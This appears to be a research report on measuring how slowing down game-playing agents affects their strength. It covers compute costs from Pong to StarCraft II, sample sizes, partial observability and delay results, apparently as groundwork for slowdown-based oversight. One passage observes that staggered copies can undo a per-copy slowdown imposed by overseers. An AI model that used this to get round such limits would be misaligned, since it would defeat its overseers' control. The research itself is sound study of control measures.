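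Lopsided matches can completely hide the effect of search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four programs on a 13×13 Hex board at 100 to 1,600 simulations per move. In matches among those programs, the extra search raised one program's average score from 57% to 97%. Against KataHex, a specialised Hex engine, all four scored zero at every setting.

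The best design for an agent may also depend on how fast it runs. Neumann and Gros played fully trained Connect Four agents against each other with equal compute per move. Larger networks take longer to evaluate each position, so they got fewer search steps. They were stronger only up to a certain size, which tended to be smaller when agents had less compute per move. A slowed agent might therefore recover some strength by switching to a smaller network.

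*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several search rules in 9×9 Go and chess at different search budgets, using the same networks. The paper recommends tuning each rule's settings for the budget it will have in play. If an experimenter cuts an agent's search budget without retuning its settings, part of the measured loss of strength may come from poor tuning, which the agent's operators could fix without retraining the network.

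## How much cheaper are small games than real-time strategy games?

Jones needed about 600 GPU-hours for his whole Hex study, or 25 days on a single gaming graphics card. Repeating AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, would cost $3.24 million in rented processors, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In either game, the budget for a slowdown experiment has to cover running the game, training the agents, running the trained agents in test matches, and building and debugging it all.

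### From Pong to Dota 2

Two software libraries make the small games fast. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes games written in C, including Pong, Connect Four and Go, that each run at over a million steps per second on one processor core. The Pgx library runs tic-tac-toe, Hex, Go and other games on the graphics processor alongside the neural network, which avoids copying data back and forth. *Pgx* (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023) reports about 100,000 positions per second on one graphics card for the library's slowest game. It describes a similar library, Jumanji, as offering routing, packing and logic puzzles, which are less useful here because a slowdown experiment needs an opponent. The newest Pong figures come from *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), in which a coding agent rewrote existing games to run faster.

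MiniRTS and MicroRTS are miniature real-time strategy games that researchers wrote for experiments. Tian, Gong and colleagues introduced MiniRTS in *ELF* in 2017. It has resources, troops and hidden territory, and runs at 40,000 frames per second on one laptop core. An average game lasts about 4,000 frames, so one core can play about ten games a second. According to Facebook, where the game was developed, it can also save, reload and replay any match exactly. Tian's agent chose among nine broad commands, and scripts handled the details.

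In MicroRTS, the agent commands every unit, one square at a time. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues trained an agent that beat every past competition entry they tested, though only on one map. *InnateCoder* (2025) includes a training run with the same software. Researchers still use MicroRTS, for example in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

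The largest project in the table is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a strategy game played by two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training.

| Game and year | What the figure covers | Hardware | Time or speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 2026 | Game alone, no agent | One RTX 5090 | 275 million steps/s | Karten and colleagues |
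| Pong, 2025 | Training until solved | One RTX 5090 | 3–5 seconds | Suarez |
| 9×9 Go, 2023 | Training an AlphaZero agent | One A100 | About 8 hours | Koyamada and colleagues |
| 9×9 Hex, 2021 | Training to near-perfect play | One RTX 2080 Ti | Just under 3 hours | Jones |
| Hex, seven boards, 2021 | Whole study | RTX 2080 Ti cards | 500 GPU-hours training, 100 testing | Jones |
| MicroRTS, 2025 | 300 million training steps | One A10 | About 3 days | *InnateCoder* |
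| MicroRTS, 2021 | Training the best agent | One GPU, three virtual CPUs | About 60 hours | Huang and colleagues |
| MiniRTS, 2017 (historical) | Training an agent to beat the scripts | One GPU, six CPUs | One day | Tian and colleagues |
| StarCraft II, 2019 (historical) | Training AlphaStar's 12 agents | 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores | 44 days | Huang and colleagues |
| Dota 2, 2018–19 (historical) | Training OpenAI Five | Up to 1,536 GPUs | 180 days, spread over ten months | Berner and colleagues |

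The rows cover different achievements on different hardware, so they support only order-of-magnitude comparisons. Counting arithmetic operations avoids the differences in hardware. OpenAI Five's training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² operations. Jones capped his 9×9 runs at about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 670,000 times fewer.

Repeating AlphaStar's training on the same hardware would probably cost more than the estimated $3.24 million. The estimate covers 384 of Google's TPU v3 units for 44 days at $8 an hour each. The Register (2019) also gives the count of 384. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the estimate excludes tuning and evaluation. The estimate also omits the 50,400 CPU cores.

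### Where the computation goes

Slow game software used to be a serious obstacle even in Pong. *Dopamine* (2018), a Google research framework, trained an agent on the Atari version at about 800 frames per second. At that rate, 10 billion frames would take 145 days. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* trains a network of about 150,000 parameters on roughly 10 billion steps of Pong-like games in an hour. The two speeds are not strictly comparable, because the Atari version runs in an emulator and Dopamine's agent learns from screen images.

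A fast game saves little training time if the agent's network is large. Karten and colleagues say that simulating the game typically takes 50 to 90% of training time, but that simulation took at most 4% with their fast versions and a network of 200 million parameters. Small games need little compute partly because small networks can play them well. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, over 900 times as many as PufferAI's Pong network.

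For the same reason, the speed of the game alone is a poor guide to training speed. The C version of Pong can run at 60 million steps per second by itself, but it trained at 854,000 with a network of two million parameters. Karten and colleagues also report 35.5 million steps per second for a version that runs entirely on the graphics card. This figure needs independent confirmation, because even one learning pass at that rate would take over 400 trillion operations per second, more than an RTX 5090 should manage at the usual precision.

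An AlphaZero-style agent spends most of its training playing against itself. In Koyamada's 9×9 Go runs, self-play took more than 90% of the time because the agent ran 32 search simulations before every move. If the experimenter slows such an agent by giving it fewer simulations per move, it also becomes cheaper to train. Adding GPUs shortens training but can raise its total cost. With eight GPUs instead of one, the Go agent reached the same strength about four times sooner, so it used about twice as many GPU-hours.

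Test matches can also take a large share of the compute. Jones played about 700 million, at around 1,000 per second on each GPU. That works out to nearly 200 GPU-hours, so the 100 he reports may be the elapsed time with his two GPUs running in parallel.

### Engineering

Berner and colleagues had to keep adapting OpenAI Five to changes in their own code and in Dota 2, whose rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Retraining from scratch each time would have cost too much, so they developed ways to transfer the trained network to the changed system, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. They switched to one new version of the game just eight days before the match against the world champions.

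Pong fits in 225 lines of C. Karten's coding agent translated it into faster code for five cents in model fees, and an experimenter could add a speed ratio to a program of that size in an afternoon. Larger games are becoming cheap to translate too. The same method produced a fast version of a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code. That cost about $6, a figure Karten and colleagues extrapolated from part of the work. But the method needs source code or a full set of rules, and StarCraft II's source code isn't public.

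Checking the new program is harder than writing it. When the agent translated a physics simulation of a running robot and could test it only by comparing complete runs, it still hadn't found its errors after 42 attempts. Testing each component separately exposed them immediately. An experimenter who adds action ratios to a game should also test the turn order separately, because a mistake there could look like an effect of speed.

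### Why the clock matters

If a game runs by the wall clock, as Leong's did, speeding it up would slow the agent relative to the game, so a 20-minute game has to take 20 minutes. Running many games on one computer is also risky, because they share the processor and delay each other unpredictably.

With a simulated clock, the computer can skip any waiting and run thousands of games in parallel without changing the results. In the custom Pong from *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), a full game to 21 points takes two to four seconds with the artificial delays switched off. Berner and colleagues ran Dota 2 at half its normal speed during training because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

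StarCraft II can also run this way. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent in an early version of AlphaStar experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days, about 5,200 times faster than real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a later version, in which a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting affected real-time matches but not training. Having to play in real time is therefore more a limit of Leong's set-up than of StarCraft II, and removing that limit would still leave the cost of training.

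### How many games does the experiment need?

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 50 Elo points, less than half of what each halving of speed costs in the simplest form of Leong's product. The stronger player then scores 57.15%, and the number of games needed to distinguish this from 50% is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.5715 × 0.4285))² / (0.5715 − 0.5)² ≈ 380

The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty when the players are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real 50-point difference. Detecting a 25-point difference would require about four times as many games. With ten games per setting, the number Leong played, the experimenter could reliably detect only a lead of at least about 420 points.

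A grid of ten speed ratios and ten agent sizes has 100 combinations. If each one plays a single fixed opponent, the grid needs about 38,000 games. This is a minimum for several reasons:

- Pairing each of ten slowed agents with each of ten full-speed agents, at all ten ratios, takes 1,000 comparisons and 380,000 games.
- Testing whether two combinations differ from each other, instead of from an even score, takes about 760 games for each.
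- In a lopsided match, distinguishing a lead of 350 points from one of 300 takes about 850 games.

The experimenter also has to train several agents at each setting, as Neumann and Gros did with their six repeats, because extra games can't show whether one agent was lucky in training. This adds compute for training instead of testing.

The table estimates the bill for the basic grid, with one separately trained agent per combination:

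| Game | Training 100 agents | Playing 38,000 test games |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 GPU-hours | A few minutes |
| 9×9 Hex | 300 GPU-hours | About a minute |
| MicroRTS | 6,000 GPU-hours | Up to a day and a half |
| StarCraft II | $27 million | 530–790 days on one machine at normal speed |

The Pong row includes an hour of training per agent, far longer than Suarez's few seconds, because an opponent that is also learning is harder to beat. An hour is still too little for the larger networks, since 10 billion steps take over three hours at 854,000 steps per second. The testing time assumes 10,000 steps per game. For MicroRTS, it assumes games of 4,000 steps, the limit in Huang's tests, at the speed of *InnateCoder*'s training run. The StarCraft II row uses a twelfth of AlphaStar's estimated cost for each agent and assumes games of 20 to 30 minutes.

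At an assumed round price of $1 per GPU-hour, training costs $100 for Pong, $6,000 for MicroRTS and $27 million for StarCraft II. Running the training six times would take 600 GPU-hours for Pong, the size of Jones's study, and 36,000 for MicroRTS, or about four years on one GPU. Training each agent at all speed ratios at once, as the commenter on Leong's post suggested, could cut the number of training runs from 100 to ten in any of these games.

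The StarCraft II figure overstates the gap, because a slowdown experiment needs agents of varied strength rather than a hundred grandmaster-level agents. AlphaStar's developers ran a smaller version of such an experiment. They varied how many actions per minute the agent could take, from none to unlimited, and saved computation by using one map, one pairing of races and at most 10 billion training steps. Lowering the limit from its standard setting significantly weakened the agent. Raising it did too, perhaps because the agent then spent its training on fine control of its units instead of learning varied strategies. PufferAI's software runs 10 billion steps of Pong in about an hour, but with a far smaller network.

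### When the player is a language model

Small games lose most of this advantage when a language model plays. An experimenter who uses an existing model doesn't pay for training, which is the largest cost with StarCraft II, and running the model costs more than running any game. At the speed of DeepSeek's service in Wen's experiments, a 4,000-token reply takes about three minutes. The C version of Pong could advance 11 billion steps in that time.

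The cost depends on how many replies a game requires and how long they are. If both players move at the same speed, each makes at most about 40 moves on a 9×9 tic-tac-toe board. Tian's agent made about 80 decisions per game in MiniRTS. A 20-minute game of StarCraft II takes about 200 replies at GPT-3.5's normal reply time of about six seconds. Pong could take thousands if the model chose a direction at every step, which would make it the most expensive of the four.

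With 40 replies of 4,000 tokens in each game of tic-tac-toe, one model would produce about 6 billion tokens over the 38,000 games. At DeepSeek's speed, a single stream would take nine years. StarCraft II, with 200 replies of the same length per game, would take 45 years, so tic-tac-toe would be about five times cheaper. For trained agents, the difference between Pong and StarCraft II is a factor of 270,000. Sending many requests at once reduces the waiting time without reducing the cost, but it is safe only with a simulated clock, because a busy server could otherwise slow the player down by an unknown amount.

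## Does it matter whether the agent can see the whole state of the game?

StarCraft II hides most of the map from each player, while tic-tac-toe and Pong show both players everything. The commenter on Leong's post thought a fully visible game (an MDP, in their description) might be enough for a slowdown experiment. It probably is enough for measuring how much a player loses by acting less often. But in a game with hidden information, a slow player also learns less, so the same slowdown could do more harm. A delay can also hide part of the state in a game that is otherwise fully visible.

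### MDPs, POMDPs and beliefs

Formally, an MDP has five parts, written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, and A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its value.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The transition probabilities P depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how the game reached that state. A tic-tac-toe board meets this condition because the order in which the players placed their marks doesn't affect what can happen next.

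A POMDP adds a set of observations, Ω, and a function O(o | s), the probability of observing o when the true state is s. The agent receives only o. Two states can look identical but require different actions, so the agent may need to remember what it saw earlier.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the traditional solution, which is to keep a *belief*, a probability for each state the game might be in. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b to

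b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts which state the game has moved to since the last observation, and O gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation. (The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1.) The belief contains everything from the past that is relevant to the next decision, so the agent can treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This makes the problem much larger, because a game with a thousand states has infinitely many beliefs, each a list of a thousand probabilities. Most agents instead use a network with memory to learn a compressed summary of the past.

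### Adding a second player

Neither definition includes an opponent. A *Markov game* does. Each player has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on both players' actions, as P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). If player 2 has a fixed policy π₂ that depends only on the current state, player 1 can average over its opponent's choices:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over a₂

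For player 1, the game is then an ordinary MDP. In self-play, however, the opponent keeps learning, so P₁ keeps changing and player 1 has no fixed MDP to solve. Tic-tac-toe and Pong between two learning agents are therefore Markov games, and calling them MDPs is shorthand for saying that both players see the full state.

The difference matters because the best policy in an MDP is only the best reply to one opponent. The Street Fighter II agents that won by repeating a single trick had found good replies to the built-in fighters, but most failed against new characters.

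Hidden information makes training harder. A player that always puts its hidden pieces in the same places is easy to beat, so good play often requires some randomness. AlphaZero's ordinary search also requires the current position as input, so an experimenter would have to replace or adapt that search for a game that hides the opponent's moves.

### Hiding part of Pong, tic-tac-toe and Hex

Pong can be a POMDP or nearly an MDP, depending on how many images the agent sees at once. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out that one image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so an agent that sees only that image faces a POMDP. DQN, the standard Atari agent of the time, received the last four images together, which show the ball's motion and make the game nearly an MDP. Hausknecht and Stone found no game among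 the 49 in DQN's original tests that was still partially observable with four images.

They then made Pong partially observable again by blanking each image with a probability of one half. If an agent needs at least two visible images to work out the ball's velocity, the last four images will include too few visible ones 31% of the time, and the last ten about 1% of the time. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a positive score is a win. In this "flickering" Pong, DQN with a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next, scored 12.1, while DQN without that memory scored −9.9.

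Pong was an exception, though. In the nine other flickering games, memory brought no systematic improvement, and in Beam Rider the recurrent agent scored 618 against DQN's 1,686. These results date from 2015, but they show that the same kind of missing information can matter a lot in one game and little in another. An experimenter who writes a new version of Pong can avoid the problem by giving the agent the ball's velocity as a number.

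In *phantom tic-tac-toe*, each player sees only its own marks. A player who tries to mark an occupied cell learns that the opponent is there. Depending on the version, the player then tries another cell or loses its turn. *Dark Hex* applies the same rules to Hex.

In these games, an agent's beliefs are easy to calculate. Suppose X takes the centre of a three-by-three phantom board and O replies at random. X then assigns each of the other eight cells a 1/8 probability of holding O's mark. Each attempt to place a mark also gives X information about where O has played. If X tries a corner and finds it free, the probability rises to 1/7 for each of the seven remaining cells. If the corner is occupied, X knows exactly where O's mark is.

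A slower player makes fewer such attempts for each mark that its opponent adds. On a nine-by-nine board, suppose X has placed two marks without trying an occupied cell. At equal speed, O has also placed two marks, which could be in any of 3,081 arrangements. At an action ratio of 1:2, O has placed four marks, and there are about 1.5 million possible arrangements. X therefore knows much less about the board, in addition to having fewer turns, as it would in the visible game. If trying an occupied cell uses up a turn, X has to choose between searching for O's marks and placing its own.

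### How a delay hides part of a visible game

An action ratio doesn't hide any of the game's state in ordinary tic-tac-toe. At a ratio of 1:2, the slow player still sees the whole board when it moves, and if the players follow a fixed order, the number of marks shows whose turn it is. With a delay, however, the agent chooses its action based on an old state.

The standard solution for a fixed delay is to add the pending actions to the state. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, credit Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) with introducing the delayed MDP. Muppidi and colleagues give the formula for a delay of one step, from Ramstedt and Pal (2019). The enlarged state is x = (s, a), where a is the action already on its way. If the agent now chooses action â, then

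P(x′ | x, â) = P(s′ | s, a) if a′ = â, and 0 otherwise

With a delay of k steps, the agent keeps a queue of k actions. At each step, the game carries out the oldest action and the new one joins the queue. The queue multiplies the number of states by |A|ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions available.

For example, a small version of Pong with 100 ball positions, four ball directions and ten positions for the agent's paddle has 4,000 states, ignoring the opponent's paddle. If the paddle can move up, stay still or move down, a delay of three steps multiplies this by 27, giving 108,000 states. A delay of ten steps gives about 236 million.

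Often the agent doesn't need to treat all of these states separately. Suppose its latest observation shows the paddle at row 5 but is three steps old, and the agent has since chosen up, up and down. Away from the walls, the paddle is now at row 6. The 27 possible queues lead to only seven rows, from 2 to 8, so the agent can compute the current row and discard the queue.

An unknown delay is harder to deal with. Suppose the information is equally likely to be one or three steps old, and the agent can't tell which. If it is three steps old, the paddle is at row 6 as before. If it is one step old, it already includes the first two moves, so only the final "down" remains and the paddle is at row 4. The ball will reach row 5 on the next step. The agent has to move down in the first case and up in the second, so whichever it chooses, it will miss half the time. The agent therefore faces a POMDP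 even though Pong shows the whole screen.

In a simple game, the experimenter can fix this by labelling each observation with its time step, but this may be impossible in a real system. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) explains that the total delay includes the time to observe the state, compute an action and apply it. An agent may not know how long the last two will take when it starts thinking. Muppidi and colleagues also found the enlarged state unsuitable for their agents, which choose how long to think and act by reflex in the meantime. The state would have to include every possible delay and how much of it had passed.

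A known delay can still hurt the agent's play after the queue is added. The queue gives the agent everything it needs to play as well as the delay allows, but it doesn't show what else has happened since the observation. In two-player Pong, the opponent has also moved three times, and the agent can only form a belief about those moves because they aren't in its queue. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) calculates this kind of belief by starting from the old state, multiplying the transition probabilities along each path the game could have taken, and adding the results for paths that end in the same state.

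### Loss from acting rarely and loss from acting late

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, separate these effects mathematically. They compare an agent with a perfect player that acts at every step, and split the agent's total loss into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

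The agent loses some reward because it has to explore, even if the game waits for it. It also loses reward when it doesn't act and the game falls back on its default action, and when it chooses actions based on old states.

The loss from delay has a proven lower limit in the worst case. This limit grows in proportion to 1 − pᵏ per decision, where k is the number of steps that pass while the agent computes. Each combination of state and action has a most likely next state, and p is the lowest probability among these. If the game is completely predictable, p is 1 and the delay causes no loss. If p is 0.9, the expression is 0.10 for a delay of one step, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten. These values show how the loss grows with delay, but they don't predict how many points an agent will lose.

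More hardware can remove the loss from missed frames but not the loss from delay. Suppose a network needs ten frames to choose an action. One copy acts in only one frame out of ten. Ten copies that start one frame apart can act in every frame, although each action is still based on the state ten frames earlier. Riemer and colleagues tested this arrangement with networks of up to a billion parameters. In a real-time version of Tetris on the Game Boy, agents with a million or more parameters could not beat random play with a single copy. With enough staggered copies, much larger networks scored well above random play.

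How well the arrangement worked depended on the game. In Krull, a fairly predictable Atari game, the agents exceeded human performance despite long delays. In Boxing, the opponent behaves so randomly that the agents struggled to stay at human level. This fits the formula, and it also matters for control because if overseers slow down each copy of a system but don't limit the number of copies, its operators can get it to act as often as before, though still on older information.

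Riemer and colleagues could not use the enlarged state in this arrangement. The other copies choose their actions while a given copy computes its own, so those actions are not available when it starts. This textbook solution works if the queue is already known, as when a game waits for the agent to reply, but not if other parts of the system keep acting.

Anokin and colleagues measured delay in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-style games. Each layer of their five-layer network worked on a different frame at the same time, like stations on an assembly line. The agent could therefore act often, but an observation had to pass through all five layers before it affected an action. They trained a separate agent for each delay:

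| Delay | Breakout | Seaquest | Freeway | Asterix | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 25.9 | 64.7 | 42.0 | 297 |
| 2 steps | 16.9 | 25.8 | 57.3 | 9.9 | 79 |
| 5 steps | 7.9 | 8.4 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 35 |
| 10 steps | 2.5 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 8.6 | 29 |

(The delays come from multiplying the number of layers by the time each one takes. In the last row, the agent also acts only every second step.)

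Breakout is the closest of these games to Pong, since the player moves a paddle to return a ball. A two-step delay lowered the agent's score there by about a fifth, and a ten-step delay lowered it by nearly nine tenths. In Asterix, a two-step delay lowered the score by three quarters, and longer delays made little further difference. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the undelayed scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders varied widely. Each agent had trained with the delay it was tested on, so the losses did not come from playing at an unfamiliar speed.

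A different design recovered much of the loss in some games. Anokin and colleagues added shortcuts that let recent observations skip most of the layers, and also gave the network its latest action as input. At the five-step setting, this raised the Breakout score from 7.9 to 17.0 and the Freeway score from 28.9 to 50.8, but the Asterix score reached only 13.2. The shortcuts let the agent react quickly but roughly to new information while the full network processes older information more thoroughly. Part of the loss that seemed to come from slowness therefore came from sending every observation through all the layers.

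They also made the games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it chose. The 1 − pᵏ formula suggests that this should make delay more harmful. In Breakout, the agent with the shortcuts kept about 76% of the undelayed agent's score, down from 82% in the predictable version, but in Freeway it kept 89%, up from 79%. The undelayed agent scored lower in both games than before, but delay was not clearly more harmful. The formula describes the worst possible game, so it is a poor guide to the size of the loss in any particular game.

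### How much does hidden information cost?

A fair test of visibility needs two versions of the same game that differ only in what the agent sees. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten games this way, with the same rules, rewards and actions in both versions. They trained agents without memory and agents with several kinds of memory, five times each. The table shows average scores on the easy settings, where 1 is the maximum. The memory agent shown is the type with the best overall results.

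| Game | What one version hides | No memory, visible | No memory, hidden | Memory, visible | Memory, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball, at times | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| BattleShip | Results of earlier shots | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Skittles | Obstacles, which flicker | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| CountRecall | Earlier cards | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Without memory, the agents lost at least half their score in every row. Memory recovered nearly all of the loss in BattleShip but much less in Skittles.

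Wang and colleagues define the *observability gap* as the difference between the same memory agent's scores in the visible and hidden versions of a game. In Breakout it is 0.77 − 0.49 = 0.28. *Memory bias* is their term for the effect of adding memory to an agent that doesn't need it. In visible Breakout it is 0.77 − 0.86 = −0.09, so memory made the agent worse, perhaps because the larger network is harder to train. An experimenter who compared the memoryless agent in visible Breakout with the memory agent in the hidden version would find a loss of 0.37 and wrongly attribute all of it to the missing information.

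The same mistake could spoil a slowdown experiment. A delayed agent may need memory, while a full-speed agent may not. If only the slow agent has memory, the measured loss in performance includes any loss caused by adding it. Both agents should use the same design, and the experimenter should also test the full-speed agent without memory.

Training problems can reverse the expected result. On BattleShip's hardest setting, the memory agent scored 0.47 when it could see its earlier shots and 0.60 when it couldn't. A perfect player could never benefit from seeing less, so these agents were not close to perfect. Confirming small differences between visible and hidden games therefore takes many training runs.

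Memory can also make agents vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions. When Wang and colleagues corrupted a single image, some memory agents still chose different actions 50 or 100 steps later. Changing the order of the first few images had similar effects. A full-speed agent that suddenly has to play slowly would also see an unusual sequence of observations, and its memory could carry the resulting errors forward. The off-policy handicap might therefore be larger in games that require memory. However, when Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on normal games and then tested them with flickering images, the recurrent agents kept more of their scores than the non-recurrent ones.

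A game that hides information from the agent can still run quickly. POPGym Arcade runs on a graphics card, and Wang and colleagues report that it is about 10,000 times faster than Atari games running on an ordinary processor. The extra computation comes mainly from training agents that can remember.

### Does a slow player lose more in a hidden game?

In StarCraft II, a slow player gives fewer orders, including fewer orders to scout. Its information about the enemy is older and less complete, so the orders it does give may be worse. An experiment that uses an action ratio in a fully visible board game measures only the effect of having fewer turns, so it could underestimate how much slowness hurts in StarCraft II.

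Whether the agent can see the full state also matters when observations arrive late. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) explains that random delays can deliver an older observation after a newer one. In an MDP the agent can discard the older observation because the newer one shows the full state, but in a POMDP the older one may contain information the agent has seen nowhere else. For instance, a late report from a scout could reveal an enemy base that is not visible in the latest view. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) shows that a POMDP with delays is still a POMDP, so the same methods apply in principle, but the agent has more to infer.

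It is less clear whether hidden information makes it harder for a capable player to compensate for being slow. A better player may infer more from the same few observations, as the recurrent agent did in flickering Pong. If so, extra capability could offset a slowdown more effectively in a game with hidden information than in a fully visible one, even though the slowdown does more harm. The fast player is also uncertain about the slow player's position, which could reduce the advantage of being fast.

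None of these experiments isolates the information that a player loses by being slow. Wang and colleagues changed what their agents could see but not how fast they played, and none of their games had an opponent that learned. They also chose versions with hidden information in which a perfect memory could recover the full state, so their results measure the difficulty of remembering. In phantom tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a slow player may never obtain the missing information. AlphaStar's developers limited how often their agent could act, but always in a game with hidden territory, so their results combine the effect of acting less often with the effect of seeing less.

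The closest evidence comes from Anokin and colleagues, who also tested delay in MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a small maze. In a task where it must find a key and open a door, the delayed agent scored 0.61 without memory and 0.90 with it. In MinAtar's Breakout, adding memory lowered the delayed agent's score from 7.9 to 6.5. This suggests that memory helps a delayed agent more when it also can't see the whole state of the game, but the two games differ in many other ways.

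Hex and Dark Hex would make a better comparison because they share a board, a goal and a way of slowing players down. Suppose that halving a player's turns lowers its rating by 120 Elo points in Hex and 200 in Dark Hex. The larger loss in Dark Hex would suggest that the slow player also suffers from knowing less. However, hidden information adds luck, which brings the scores of unequal players closer together and shrinks every Elo difference. The experimenter should therefore also measure how much extra training makes up for the lost turns in each game. If the player needs twice as much training in Hex and four times as much in Dark Hex, luck alone is a less likely explanation, because it would shrink the gains from training as well as the loss from slowness.

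## When does a result from a small game hold in a complex one?

Because Hex and Dark Hex differ in only one respect, an experimenter who gets different results from them knows where to look for the cause. StarCraft II differs from Hex in almost every way, and whether a Hex result holds there depends on what kind of result it is. An experiment in Hex might produce three kinds: a ranking of methods (agents that search lose less from a slowdown than agents that don't), the form of a curve (each halving of speed lowers an agent's rating by the same number of Elo points) and a constant (that number is 120). Researchers have compared all three kinds between small and large environments, though without slowing the agents down, and constants have carried over worst.

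### Do the same methods win?

In 2018, Hessel and colleagues added six published improvements to the Atari agent DQN. The combination, called Rainbow, set a new record on Atari games. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that the evidence for it took 34,200 GPU-hours, because each of the 57 games needed five runs of about five days each. They asked whether Hessel's team would have reached the same conclusions with small environments.

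They used four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the five MinAtar games in which Anokin and colleagues measured the effect of delay. Training on the slowest control problem takes under two hours on an ordinary processor. For *MinAtar*, Young and Tian (2019) shrank the Atari originals. Each game takes place on a 10×10 grid instead of a 160×210-pixel screen, and the agent has six possible actions instead of 18. The agent also receives a separate grid for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to learn what a ball looks like.

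Obando-Ceron and Castro added each improvement to DQN on its own and then removed each one from Rainbow, as Hessel's team had done. The agent with all six improvements was again the best overall, so the main conclusion held. The results differed for *distributional* learning, which predicts the whole range of rewards that might follow an action instead of only their average. It had helped on Atari, but adding it to DQN made the agent worse in some small environments, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made that agent better. In LunarLander, however, agents seemed to need it to do well.

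A later method, Munchausen learning, adjusts each reward according to how likely the agent was to choose the action. Adding it to a strong distributional agent had set a new record on Atari, but the same combination brought no clear gain in the small environments. Someone who worked only in the small environments would have kept Rainbow and might have discarded the method that set the Atari record.

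Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested a result from small environments on more complex games. DQN is usually trained with the Huber loss, a formula that limits the influence of unusually large errors, but simply squaring the errors worked much better in all nine small environments. They then trained agents on 60 Atari games, where squared errors with Adam, a newer method for updating the network, clearly beat DQN's original combination of the Huber loss and an older method, RMSProp. The result from the small environments held for agents that use Adam, but with RMSProp the Huber loss tended to be better.

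The small environments also gave conflicting results. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's distributional method with a newer one, the agent got worse in the control problems and usually better in MinAtar. They suggest that the newer method suits networks with convolutional layers, which process images and grids. The result of a slowdown experiment could easily depend on the choice of small game too. Anokin's shortcuts recovered much of the loss from delay in Breakout but very little of it in Asterix, although both are MinAtar games.

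Small environments make it possible to run enough trials to tell whether a difference is real. Obando-Ceron and Castro found their results on the control problems too uncertain to interpret with ten runs per agent, so they increased the number to 100, which should make the confidence intervals about a third as wide. A hundred runs take at most 200 hours on one processor for the slowest control problem, but would take 500 days on one GPU for a single Atari game.

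### Do the curves keep their shape?

Jones could predict results on large Hex boards from small ones, but all his boards had the same rules. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) compared tasks with almost nothing in common. In the simplest, the agent sees one handwritten digit from the MNIST collection at each step and earns a point for naming it correctly. Three more tasks come from Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The most complex is a one-on-one version of Dota 2.

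Scores from such different tasks are hard to compare, and even within one game, equal gains in score can require different gains in skill. In StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the minimum training compute needed to reach that score with a network of any size from the same family. If that minimum is 10¹⁵ operations for an average of 10 points, then every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, even if its own training used more.

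This definition guarantees that the best agents' performance rises in proportion to compute, so that part is not a discovery. The discovery is how intrinsic performance I depends on the size of the network, N, and the number of steps the agent has trained for, E:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

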